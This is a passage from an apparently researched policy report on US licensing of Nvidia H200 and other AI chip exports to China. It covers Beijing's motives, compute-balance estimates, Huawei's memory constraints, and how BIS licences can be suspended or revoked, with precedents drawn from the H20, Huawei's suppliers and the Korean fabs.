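The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Reuters attributes the import limits to concern about dependence. The conditions also fit this aim. Officials were prepared to allow some H200 imports for training, where the chip is useful because Chinese chips cannot yet match its capabilities. They wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference, where Chinese products are a more practical substitute. The proposal to tie H200 orders to purchases of Chinese chips would have helped domestic manufacturers even more directly.

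Recent orders for a weaker Nvidia product fit this explanation less well. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the quarter. If Beijing admits them all, Chinese companies will remain heavily dependent on Nvidia. But these are only orders so far, and regulators stopped purchases of a similar card in September 2025.

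Security fears probably played a larger part in the H20 warnings. The internet regulator itself raised the alleged backdoors, and officials objected most strongly to using the chips for government work. The concern had some basis, since members of Congress were proposing that exported chips report their location. But officials who believed the H200 had a serious backdoor would be unlikely to let China's leading AI companies train models on 10,000 of them. Keeping the rest in Hong Kong would not remove the risk either if mainland companies used them remotely.

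Another security concern is that the United States might cut off supplies, as it did with the H20 for three months in 2025. A Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips would be vulnerable to another cutoff, even if the chips were safe. This gives Beijing a security reason to support domestic chipmakers, so its security and industrial motives are hard to separate.

Beijing may also be using import permits to bargain with Washington. Case-by-case approval lets officials admit more or fewer chips as relations change, without announcing a new policy. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips. Holding back purchases that Nvidia wanted could have given Beijing some leverage in talks with Washington.

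The timing of the H200 restrictions weakly supports this explanation. Trump made a major concession in December 2025 when he decided to allow the chip, but Chinese customs blocked it five weeks later. Beijing could have been holding out for memory or for Blackwell chips, but it would have had just as much reason to block the H200 if it mainly wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

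## What limited sales do for each side

Chinese officials hold back H200 imports partly because they think the chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Many American politicians want to stop the exports because they think the chips would help Chinese AI companies. Both could be right, since a chip that helps Alibaba train a model may also take a sale from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The case for continuing to license sales depends on how large each effect is at the quantities the United States allows.

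### The case for selling

Nvidia and the Trump administration want AI developers everywhere to build on American technology. Developers write software for particular chips, and most have long used Nvidia's CUDA programming tools. A company with years of CUDA code has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. If it can't, it has to learn Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and its engineers then find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to this kind of feedback and thinks Chinese laboratories could give Huawei the same help.

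On this view, a ban gets Chinese customers used to Huawei's chips, while sales would take orders away from Huawei and pay for Nvidia's research. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that concern about competition from Huawei was one reason Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, though he himself thinks Huawei is falling further behind.

The White House also denies that it has been lax. Spokesperson Kush Desai called the administration's controls "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and accused Democrats of standing by while Biden let critical technologies go abroad, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

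### The case against selling

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September 2026 that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Elizabeth Warren wants Congress to set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks that include technology executives. Republican committee chairs have also put pressure on the administration, including Brian Mast, who did so by publishing the licence records.

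McGuire argues that the American lead in AI rests on computing power, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand at home, so an imported H200 adds to China's computing power and does not replace a Chinese chip. The extra computing power lets Chinese companies train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

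IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that with 100,000 H200s, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reports. With 280,000, it would match xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as it stood in March. But the largest allowance in the released records is 150,000 chips, and the big buyers had received about 10,000 each by November. At the same ratio, 10,000 chips would serve about 80 million users a month.

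Critics also argue that officials cannot keep the chips from the Chinese military. CNAS cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of organisations that won multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership. Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a cloud company could hardly refuse them access. Nvidia replies that the Chinese military has not bought its chips.

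The contract figures show that China's military buys AI from ordinary companies, as the Pentagon does, but not that it has used licensed H200s. A quantity limit is also poorly suited to preventing military use, because a military laboratory may need only a few thousand chips and a national total of 500,000 would cover that many times over. The laboratory could also rent chips or get them from smugglers. The cap makes more sense as a limit on China's total computing power.

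### How much computing officials have approved

If each of the 879,868 approved chips had the H200's processing power, their combined TPP would be:

879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion

The total of 13.9 billion is a lower bound if the 300,000 AMD chips were MI325Xs, which have a TPP of roughly 20,900 each and would bring the total to about 15.5 billion. If they were the much weaker MI308s, the total would be below 13.9 billion, but the 579,868 H200s alone account for about 9.2 billion.

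Researchers compare computing power in H100-equivalents. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the approvals equal about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 production will equal about the same amount. The approved chips come to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, which is about 23 million H100-equivalents.

The total stock of American computing is harder to estimate. You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world's AI computing at around 20 million H100s in May. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying those shares to the world total gives:

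- United States: 20,000,000 × 0.72 = 14.4 million H100-equivalents
- China: 20,000,000 × 0.10 = 2 million H100-equivalents

The approved chips would equal about 6 percent of American computing but would increase China's by about 44 percent. The size of China's increase depends on how its existing computing is counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports one estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on chip supplies and including computing rented from Western clouds, and another of 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies' workloads need. The approved chips would add about a third to either estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which would make the increase larger.

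All of these effects come from approvals. In July, Beijing was considering fewer than 200,000 chips, which would add about 10 percent to a stock of 2 million.

### Models of the balance with and without exports

Researchers have modelled how licensed chips change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Most compare the chips each side gains in a single year, which exaggerates the effect of exports on the total stock.

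IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) appeared the day before Trump announced the policy. It assumes that China will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China if developers use 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they use 4-bit numbers. The ratio rises because Blackwell chips run about three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, while Huawei's chips and the H200 run no faster.

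IFP then models unlimited H200 sales to China, which the January rule does not allow, in nine scenarios that vary Chinese demand and chip supply. In these scenarios, Chinese companies spend as much as they would have spent on Blackwells but get only 70 percent as much computing, and Beijing adds up to $15 billion in subsidies. In some scenarios, production for China also takes capacity away from Blackwells. The American advantage falls to between 1.3 and 4.0 with 8-bit numbers and between 2.1 and 6.7 with 4-bit numbers.

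McGuire estimates that in the case most favourable to Huawei, it makes two million chips in 2026 and Nvidia makes 6.75 million, but Huawei's chips provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Nvidia exported three million H200s to China, they would carry about 9 percent of the computing power it produces. Taking Nvidia's total as 100, China would then have 13 (4 from Huawei and 9 from Nvidia) and everyone else 91, a ratio of about 7 to 1 instead of 25 to 1. McGuire calculates that China could not produce that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029.

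CNAS estimated that the cap would allow exports of 890,000 H200-equivalents, while Chinese factories would make 390,000 in 2026. Those exports would more than triple the new computing available to China. Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei and Nvidia leaves out exports, but adding the approved chips to Huawei's output gives a similar ratio.

| Study | Exports to China in one year | Ratio without exports | Ratio with exports |
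|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, 8-bit | Unlimited H200s | 21 to 1 | 1.3–4.0 to 1 |
| IFP, 4-bit | Unlimited H200s | 49 to 1 | 2.1–6.7 to 1 |
| McGuire, high Huawei output | 3,000,000 H200s | 25 to 1 | about 7 to 1 |
| CNAS, with Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia | 890,000 H200-equivalents | 59 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, with the approved chips added | 879,868 chips | 26 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

The last three rows compare Nvidia's worldwide output, some of which goes to other countries, with China's. They leave out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD on the American side and from Huawei's smaller competitors on the Chinese side. In the last two rows, the H200s come from existing stock and do not reduce Nvidia's output for other buyers.

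In all the models, the United States keeps its lead at the quantities officials have approved, but the lead shrinks a great deal because China starts with so little. If Beijing admits only 200,000 chips, Epoch AI's ratio falls from 26 to about 21.

### Why the answers depend on Chinese memory

Without exports, the estimated ratio ranges from 25 to 1 to 59 to 1, mainly because estimates of Chinese production differ. CNAS averaged two production forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and Bloomberg reported plans for 600,000, plus 100,000 of a better model that CNAS treats as equal to an H100. A 910C has about 76 percent of an H200's processing power, so the first forecast equals 228,000 H200s and the second 556,000, for an average of about 390,000.

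The table converts the other estimates in the same way. It counts Huawei's newer Ascend 950 as half an H100, following Epoch AI.

| Estimate of 2026 production | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Approved chips as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2026 | 300,000–700,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| McGuire, median | 1,000,000 | about 630,000 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1.0 |
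| McGuire, high | 2,000,000 | about 1,260,000 | 0.7 |

The approvals more than doubled what China could make if CNAS's estimate is right, but they are smaller than domestic production if McGuire's high estimate is right.

Most of the disagreement comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. Huawei has been able to get more processors than HBM. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked memory for the rest. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei finished 800,000 that year, largely with foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled.

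Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

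Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output could fall in 2027 unless CXMT expands quickly. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. That forecast excludes chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, so it probably understates China's total.

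Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. If that memory comes from a new Chinese factory, most forecasts are too low. If it comes from old foreign stock, Huawei will have trouble sustaining its output.

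Even with far more HBM, Huawei would produce much less than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, with China making 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia two years earlier.

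### Caps of 10, 25 and 50 percent

The table shows how many chips the US-sales cap would allow at percentages below the current 50%. The lower estimate uses the sales data behind the ceiling of 450,000 to 540,000 H200s, and the higher one uses CNAS's figures, which include AMD's MI325X. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Huawei.

| Cap | Lower estimate | CNAS estimate | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Nvidia's output compared with China's new supply |
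|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports | 0 | 0 | 0% | 26 to 1 |
| 10% | 90,000–108,000 | 178,000 | 10–20% | 22–24 to 1 |
| 25% | 225,000–270,000 | 445,000 | 26–51% | 17–21 to 1 |
| 50% | 450,000–540,000 | 890,000 | 51–101% | 13–17 to 1 |

Uncertainty about Nvidia's US sales matters as much as the percentage chosen for the cap. A 25 percent cap using CNAS's sales figures allows about as many chips as a 50 percent cap using the lower estimate. If officials debated the percentage without publishing Nvidia's US sales, they would leave out the other number needed to calculate the limit.

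The choice of chip matters even more. A cap set at only 10 percent of Nvidia's American Blackwell sales up to late October 2025 would let China buy the equivalent of about 540,000 H200s. On the lower estimate, the 50 percent cap for the H200 allows the same number.

A lower cap might not change how many chips reach the mainland. Beijing was considering letting in fewer than 200,000, and a 25 percent cap would still allow all of them. A 10 percent cap based on the lower estimate would not, because Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 were already about 89,000 chips. The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong exceed every ceiling in the table except the 50 percent cap based on CNAS's figures.

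### What Chinese companies buy when they can

Chinese developers have generally preferred Nvidia. Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese developers' orders for more than two million H200s by January 2026 suggest this preference has lasted. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

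This supports the claim that Chinese companies would buy American chips, but those companies have also learned to manage with fewer. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) examined a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. The paper concluded that those chips could plausibly run DeepSeek's models for its users and do much of the later stages of training, but found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for pre-training, the most demanding stage.

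The delivery company Meituan went further, saying it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked the claim by estimating how much computation the training would need. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text) would take about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed, this would take about 33 days, allowing for failures. They judged Meituan's account feasible, but nobody outside the company can verify it. LongCat also performs below the leading models.

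Chinese chips still lag Nvidia's by much more in training models than in running finished ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of three to five Ascend chips when running models, but eight to ten when training large ones. Training a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and around five on 50,000 GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

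Chinese chips gained market share partly because American controls and Beijing's own restrictions kept out most of Nvidia's products. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026. Its competitor Cambricon shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025. James concluded in August 2026 that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that the United States is already out of it. But Reuters reported orders for more than three million Nvidia graphics cards in October, which suggests that these conclusions are premature.

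Washington's halt to H20 sales in 2025 also weakened the dependence argument within China. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found that some commentators cited the halt as proof that Washington could withdraw access at any time. Others argued that China needed the chips to avoid falling behind in AI. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it might cut off supplies, but each cutoff gives Chinese companies more reason to prepare for another.

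### Whether sales slow Huawei

As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imported H200s mostly add to China's computing power rather than take customers from Huawei. Huawei currently has no chips to spare. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand even within China, according to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Huawei also cut the planned size of its next large computing system from 15,488 chips to 4,096.

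The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing can create demand for Chinese chips no matter what the United States sells, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference is consistent with this claim.

Sales could still slow Huawei, because if DeepSeek's best engineers work on H200s, they spend less time improving Huawei's CANN software. Beijing's caution is evidence that Chinese officials take this risk seriously, but it also means they will limit imports before the effect becomes large. IFP notes that DeepSeek was already working with Huawei while it had Nvidia chips, so some of this help would continue even if sales went ahead.

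Chinese laboratories' statements support the critics' claim that more chips would help. According to McGuire, in December 2025 DeepSeek named computing power as its main constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders also lowered expectations of overtaking the United States, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported. Companies that want import permits have a reason to stress the shortage, but the high prices they pay for smuggled chips also suggest that chips are scarce.

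### Money for American research

China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, McGuire writes, so sales there once paid for a good deal of research. Licensed sales are now much smaller. Roll Call reported that H200s sold in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the share was about 2.2 percent in the quarter to October 25.

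If Nvidia sold all 579,868 approved H200s at $27,000 each, it would receive about $15.7 billion, before a tariff of up to 25 percent. Its data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in one quarter, or about $430 billion a year at that rate, so the approved chips would add less than 4 percent to a year's revenue. The two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have brought in $54 billion at the same price, but that many chips would exceed every published estimate of the US-sales cap.

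Selling old H200s that Americans no longer want brings in extra money, but making new ones for China would displace more valuable chips. The argument that sales fund research is therefore fairly good for chips in stock and poor for new production.

A few hundred thousand chips are too few to keep China's developers dependent on CUDA or to finance much research, which are the benefits supporters expect from sales. Sales large enough to achieve either would also give China the computing power that critics fear.

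### Limiting volume or limiting quality

The United States limits both the performance and the number of AI chips that can be sold to China. Which limit is more useful depends on what the government wants to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology said in February that licensing H200s while Congress considered restricting cloud access sent mixed signals about those goals.

A limit on chip quality works only if buyers cannot make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. IFP argues that buyers of H200s largely can. Nvidia has advertised its GB200 system as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, but that figure compares 4-bit with 8-bit models, uses a task that suits the GB200's larger network, and ignores price. IFP divides the figure by 2 for the number format, 3.5 for the network and 2.5 for the price, which leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The network adjustment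 assumes that China could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. Without that assumption, IFP puts the GB200's advantage at 2.5 to 5 times for typical large models.

For training, IFP compares clusters of equal speed. A server with eight B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and one with eight H200s performs 16 quadrillion. Matching one B300 server therefore takes 2.25 H200 servers. At the median rental prices IFP uses, those servers cost 1.23 times as much. They also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and 1.52 times as much power. In a typical cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent, so the relative cost is:

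0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

IFP rounds the extra cost to about 50 percent. A Chinese company could pay that, perhaps with government help, if it could buy enough chips. Restricting the company to an older chip raises its costs but doesn't cap how much it can build, as a limit on the number of chips would. The extra cost will be much larger if developers learn to train models with 4-bit numbers, because the H200 would then offer only about 20 percent as much computing per dollar as the B300.

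Volume is the better thing to limit if the aim is to preserve the American lead in total computing. Huawei's position supports this. It plans to connect thousands of weaker chips to compete with Nvidia's systems, but it cannot make enough of them. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Quality limits are easier to enforce than volume limits, because a laboratory can test a chip before export, while officials have trouble counting chips afterwards. They also matter more as Chinese products improve. In late 2025, IFP and McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). If it meets that date,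 the H200 will soon be valuable to China mainly because Nvidia can supply it in large numbers.

A volume limit still needs a measure of chip quality, since 500,000 Blackwells are worth far more than 500,000 H200s, but TPP is an imperfect one. A B300 performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplied by 4 bits, that gives a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H200's. At 8 bits, which developers used more often when IFP wrote, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. TPP also ignores memory, so an H20 counts as only 15 percent of an H200, although IFP considers it highly competitive for its price in some work with finished models. Limiting both total TPP and total memory bandwidth would cover uses that depend on processing speed and uses that depend on memory bandwidth.

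Any fixed quantity of chips also matters less over time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 500,000 H200s' share of the computing power sold in a quarter would fall by 60 percent after one year and 84 percent after two.

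## How the executive branch continues, suspends or revokes sales

After the US approves H200 sales, Beijing can take months to permit them, and US policy can change in the meantime. BIS can revoke a licence without warning, or leave it in force and make the next one harder to get.

### The life of a licence

Part 750 of the EAR, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, governs what happens after approval. A licence for goods limits the quantity and total dollar value that can be shipped, and generally lasts four years. If BIS licensed 50,000 H200s for the Shanghai cloud company in May 2026 at $27,000 each, Nvidia could ship them in batches until May 2030, up to a total value of $1.35 billion.

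Unless the licence sets a different tolerance, shipments may exceed the stated value by up to 10 percent, to $1.485 billion in this case. If the price rose to $30,000 per chip, Nvidia could ship 49,500 chips and would need a replacement licence for the last 500. The quantity has no such tolerance, so once Nvidia has shipped 50,000 chips, the licence is used up, even if it has years left to run. To ship more, Nvidia has to apply again under the review policy in force at the time.

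An exporter can ask BIS for a licence lasting more than four years, for example because production takes too long. It can also make some changes to the licensed sale without telling BIS, such as updating the buyer's address within the same country. A buyer like New Matrix, whose registered office was empty, could therefore move elsewhere in China after the licence is approved without BIS's agreement, unless a licence condition prevented it. BIS could write such a condition, since the January rule already requires a description of the site's security.

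A licence is void from the day of issue if the applicant made a false statement or concealed an important fact. This is worse for an exporter than revocation, because shipments already made under the licence become unlicensed too.

### Revocation, review policy and letters to companies

Under section 750.8, every licence is subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS can stop a shipment at any stage and can order the carrier to return or unload goods already in transit. BIS gives applicants its reasons and 20 days to respond before refusing a licence, but it gives neither before revoking a licence that a company already holds.

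BIS can revoke a licence even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. It amended its regulations to make clear that it could do so to prevent a sale in which the United States later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest" (BIS, 2011). A summit that goes badly could therefore be sufficient grounds for revocation.

A change in review policy applies to later applications. Existing licences remain valid unless BIS names them in a revocation. If BIS restored the presumption of denial for H200s, Nvidia could still ship the Shanghai company's chips until 2030.

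BIS can also tell a company by letter that a product now needs a licence. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and BIS doesn't have to publish it, so the public usually learns of it when the company tells its investors.

| Action | What changes | Effect on existing licences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | One or more licences | They end | Huawei's suppliers, 2024 |
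| New review policy | How officials judge later applications | None | H200, January 2026 |
| Letter to a company | Whether it needs a licence | Usually none, because it had not needed one | H20, April 2025 |

Under the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, BIS can issue a temporary denial order against a company it suspects of violations. The order typically bars the company from taking part in any export under the EAR, whatever the product.

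### The H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 in China, which it had not needed before. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 they added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia told investors the next day.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. The charge was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and few other customers wanted it. AMD, which received the same instruction about its MI308, recorded a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose $1.5 billion in sales in 2025.

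In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. Becher attributes this to intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing, and reports that both companies' shares rose more than 4 percent. BIS issued the first licences in August, around the time the companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the sales.

The licence requirement stayed in place. Officials had reopened the trade by granting licences, so they could close it again by refusing or revoking them, without issuing a new rule.

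After the US allowed H20 sales again, large orders never came, and sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Nvidia blamed geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. The three-month US halt therefore caused Nvidia to lose most of a market it had expected to be worth several billion dollars a quarter.

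### Huawei's suppliers in 2024

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but BIS kept licensing some sales to it, mostly of less advanced products. In April 2024 Huawei released a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress demanded to know why Intel was allowed to supply the chip.

On May 7 the Commerce Department revoked licences held by the American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, with immediate effect. The licences covered consumer products from Intel and chips for 4G phones and Wi-Fi from Qualcomm. Reuters later reported that BIS had revoked eight licences for sales to Huawei in the first half of the year.

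Neither Intel nor Qualcomm published the amount it lost. Intel had forecast quarterly revenue of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, but then expected to finish below the midpoint. It reported $12.8 billion, about $200 million below the midpoint, though other parts of its business also affected the result. Qualcomm had already told investors that it expected its chip sales to Huawei to end after 2024.

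Neither company has announced that BIS restored its licence. The revocations cost much less than the H20 halt because Huawei was one customer, while the H20 letter affected every Chinese buyer. This case is the closest precedent for H200s because BIS withdrew permission it had already given, after political criticism of a lawful sale. The H200 approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list have drawn similar criticism.

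### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China using American equipment. In October 2023 BIS gave their Chinese factories open-ended permission to receive this equipment by naming them "validated end users". Suppliers could then ship approved items to the factories without applying for a licence each time.

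On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission in 120 days. It said it intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology. BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, ten times the number it later expected from the H200 policy.

The companies and the South Korean government negotiated with American officials during the notice period. Bloomberg reported in September that the officials had proposed yearly approvals for exact quantities of equipment. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US government had granted both companies approval for 2026. Neither company reported lost sales.

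| Case | Notice | Reported cost | What restored the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, April 2025 | None | $4.5 billion charge and about $10.5 billion in lost Nvidia sales | Licences in August 2025, though few orders followed |
| Huawei's suppliers, May 2024 | None | Not published | Nothing announced |
| Korean factories, August 2025 | 120 days | None reported | Yearly approvals for 2026 |

The Korean factories still receive supplies, but they can no longer plan equipment purchases years ahead, as they could under open-ended permission. Because their approvals are now yearly, American officials can reduce the quantities by approving less the next time, without revoking anything. They could do the same with H200s if BIS issued licences for one year instead of four.

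BIS gave the Korean companies notice, probably because a sudden halt would have damaged allied businesses and the world's supply of memory chips. The United States has no comparable reason to protect Chinese buyers of H200s, so the Huawei case is a better guide to how much warning they would get.

### Who decides

The Commerce Department formally has the power to revoke licences. Part 750 lets the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications and appeal decisions as far as the president, but it does not require BIS to consult them before revoking a licence or give them a procedure for reopening one. If the Defense Department is overruled on the Shanghai company's licence and later finds new evidence against the buyer, it has to persuade Commerce or go to the president outside the licensing process.

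In practice the president has made the largest decisions. Trump announced the H200 sales on social media in December 2025, saying he had informed Xi. BIS wrote the rule afterwards. In August 2025 BIS began issuing H20 licences two days after Huang met Trump, according to the Financial Times.

Commerce has more influence over individual sales. Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200s faster, according to The Information's sources. He could presumably revoke licences just as quickly. State and Defense can slow an approval by appealing.

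The Treasury and the National Security Council have no vote on ordinary licences, but they have shaped policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues H200 licences, but it did not control the most important chip rule of the autumn, the remote-access rule. BIS announced on November 15, 2026 that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury's role makes sense given that its secretary, Scott Bessent, has led much of the economic negotiation with China. BIS may have wanted to show that the rule had White House support, or to make clear that it was not the bureau's own work.

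A company that wants to keep selling therefore needs support from more than BIS. Huang's access to Trump helped Nvidia a great deal in 2025. He resigned in November 2026, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* connects the greater scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales to revelations that he had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Within a week, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

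### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

American officials have disagreed in public about whether chips are part of the bargaining with China. In June 2025 Bessent told senators that the United States had not traded chips for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets whose supply China dominates. A month later, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that resuming H20 sales was part of the agreement on magnets. Bessent then called the H20 a negotiating chip.

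The United States has included at least one export control in a written bargain with China. After Trump met Xi in October 2025, the White House published terms under which the United States suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths. The terms did not include the H200. A Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan describes the H200 sales as a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, but the public documents behind the sales (Trump's announcement, BIS's rule and the tariff proclamation) are all American. China's foreign ministry responded to Trump's announcement with general remarks about cooperation, and Chinese customs blocked the chip five weeks later.

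The United States and China may have reached an understanding about H200s, but neither published a promise to sell or buy any number of them. The United States could therefore revoke the licences, or China could refuse the chips, without breaking a published commitment. An unwritten arrangement is easier for both leaders to defend at home, but Nvidia and its customers cannot rely on it.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 revived the question of whether the Trump administration had bargained with export controls. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", Roll Call reported. The White House replied that its controls were stricter than any before, which does not settle whether it had bargained with them. Beijing itself also objects to the controls. Earlier in the year, it said that bills before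 Congress to tighten them would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the announced result of the September meeting was a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These could reduce the risk of accidents, but they do not commit the United States to sell any chips.

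BIS released the remote-access rule days before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) presented it as a tightening ahead of the talks. The timing is evidence against the simplest version of Schumer's charge, since an administration intent on trading away its controls would be unlikely to add one that week. But Trump's negotiators could also have wanted a new restriction they could later offer to relax. The rule took effect on November 19 as planned, and BIS can still change it after the public comment period.

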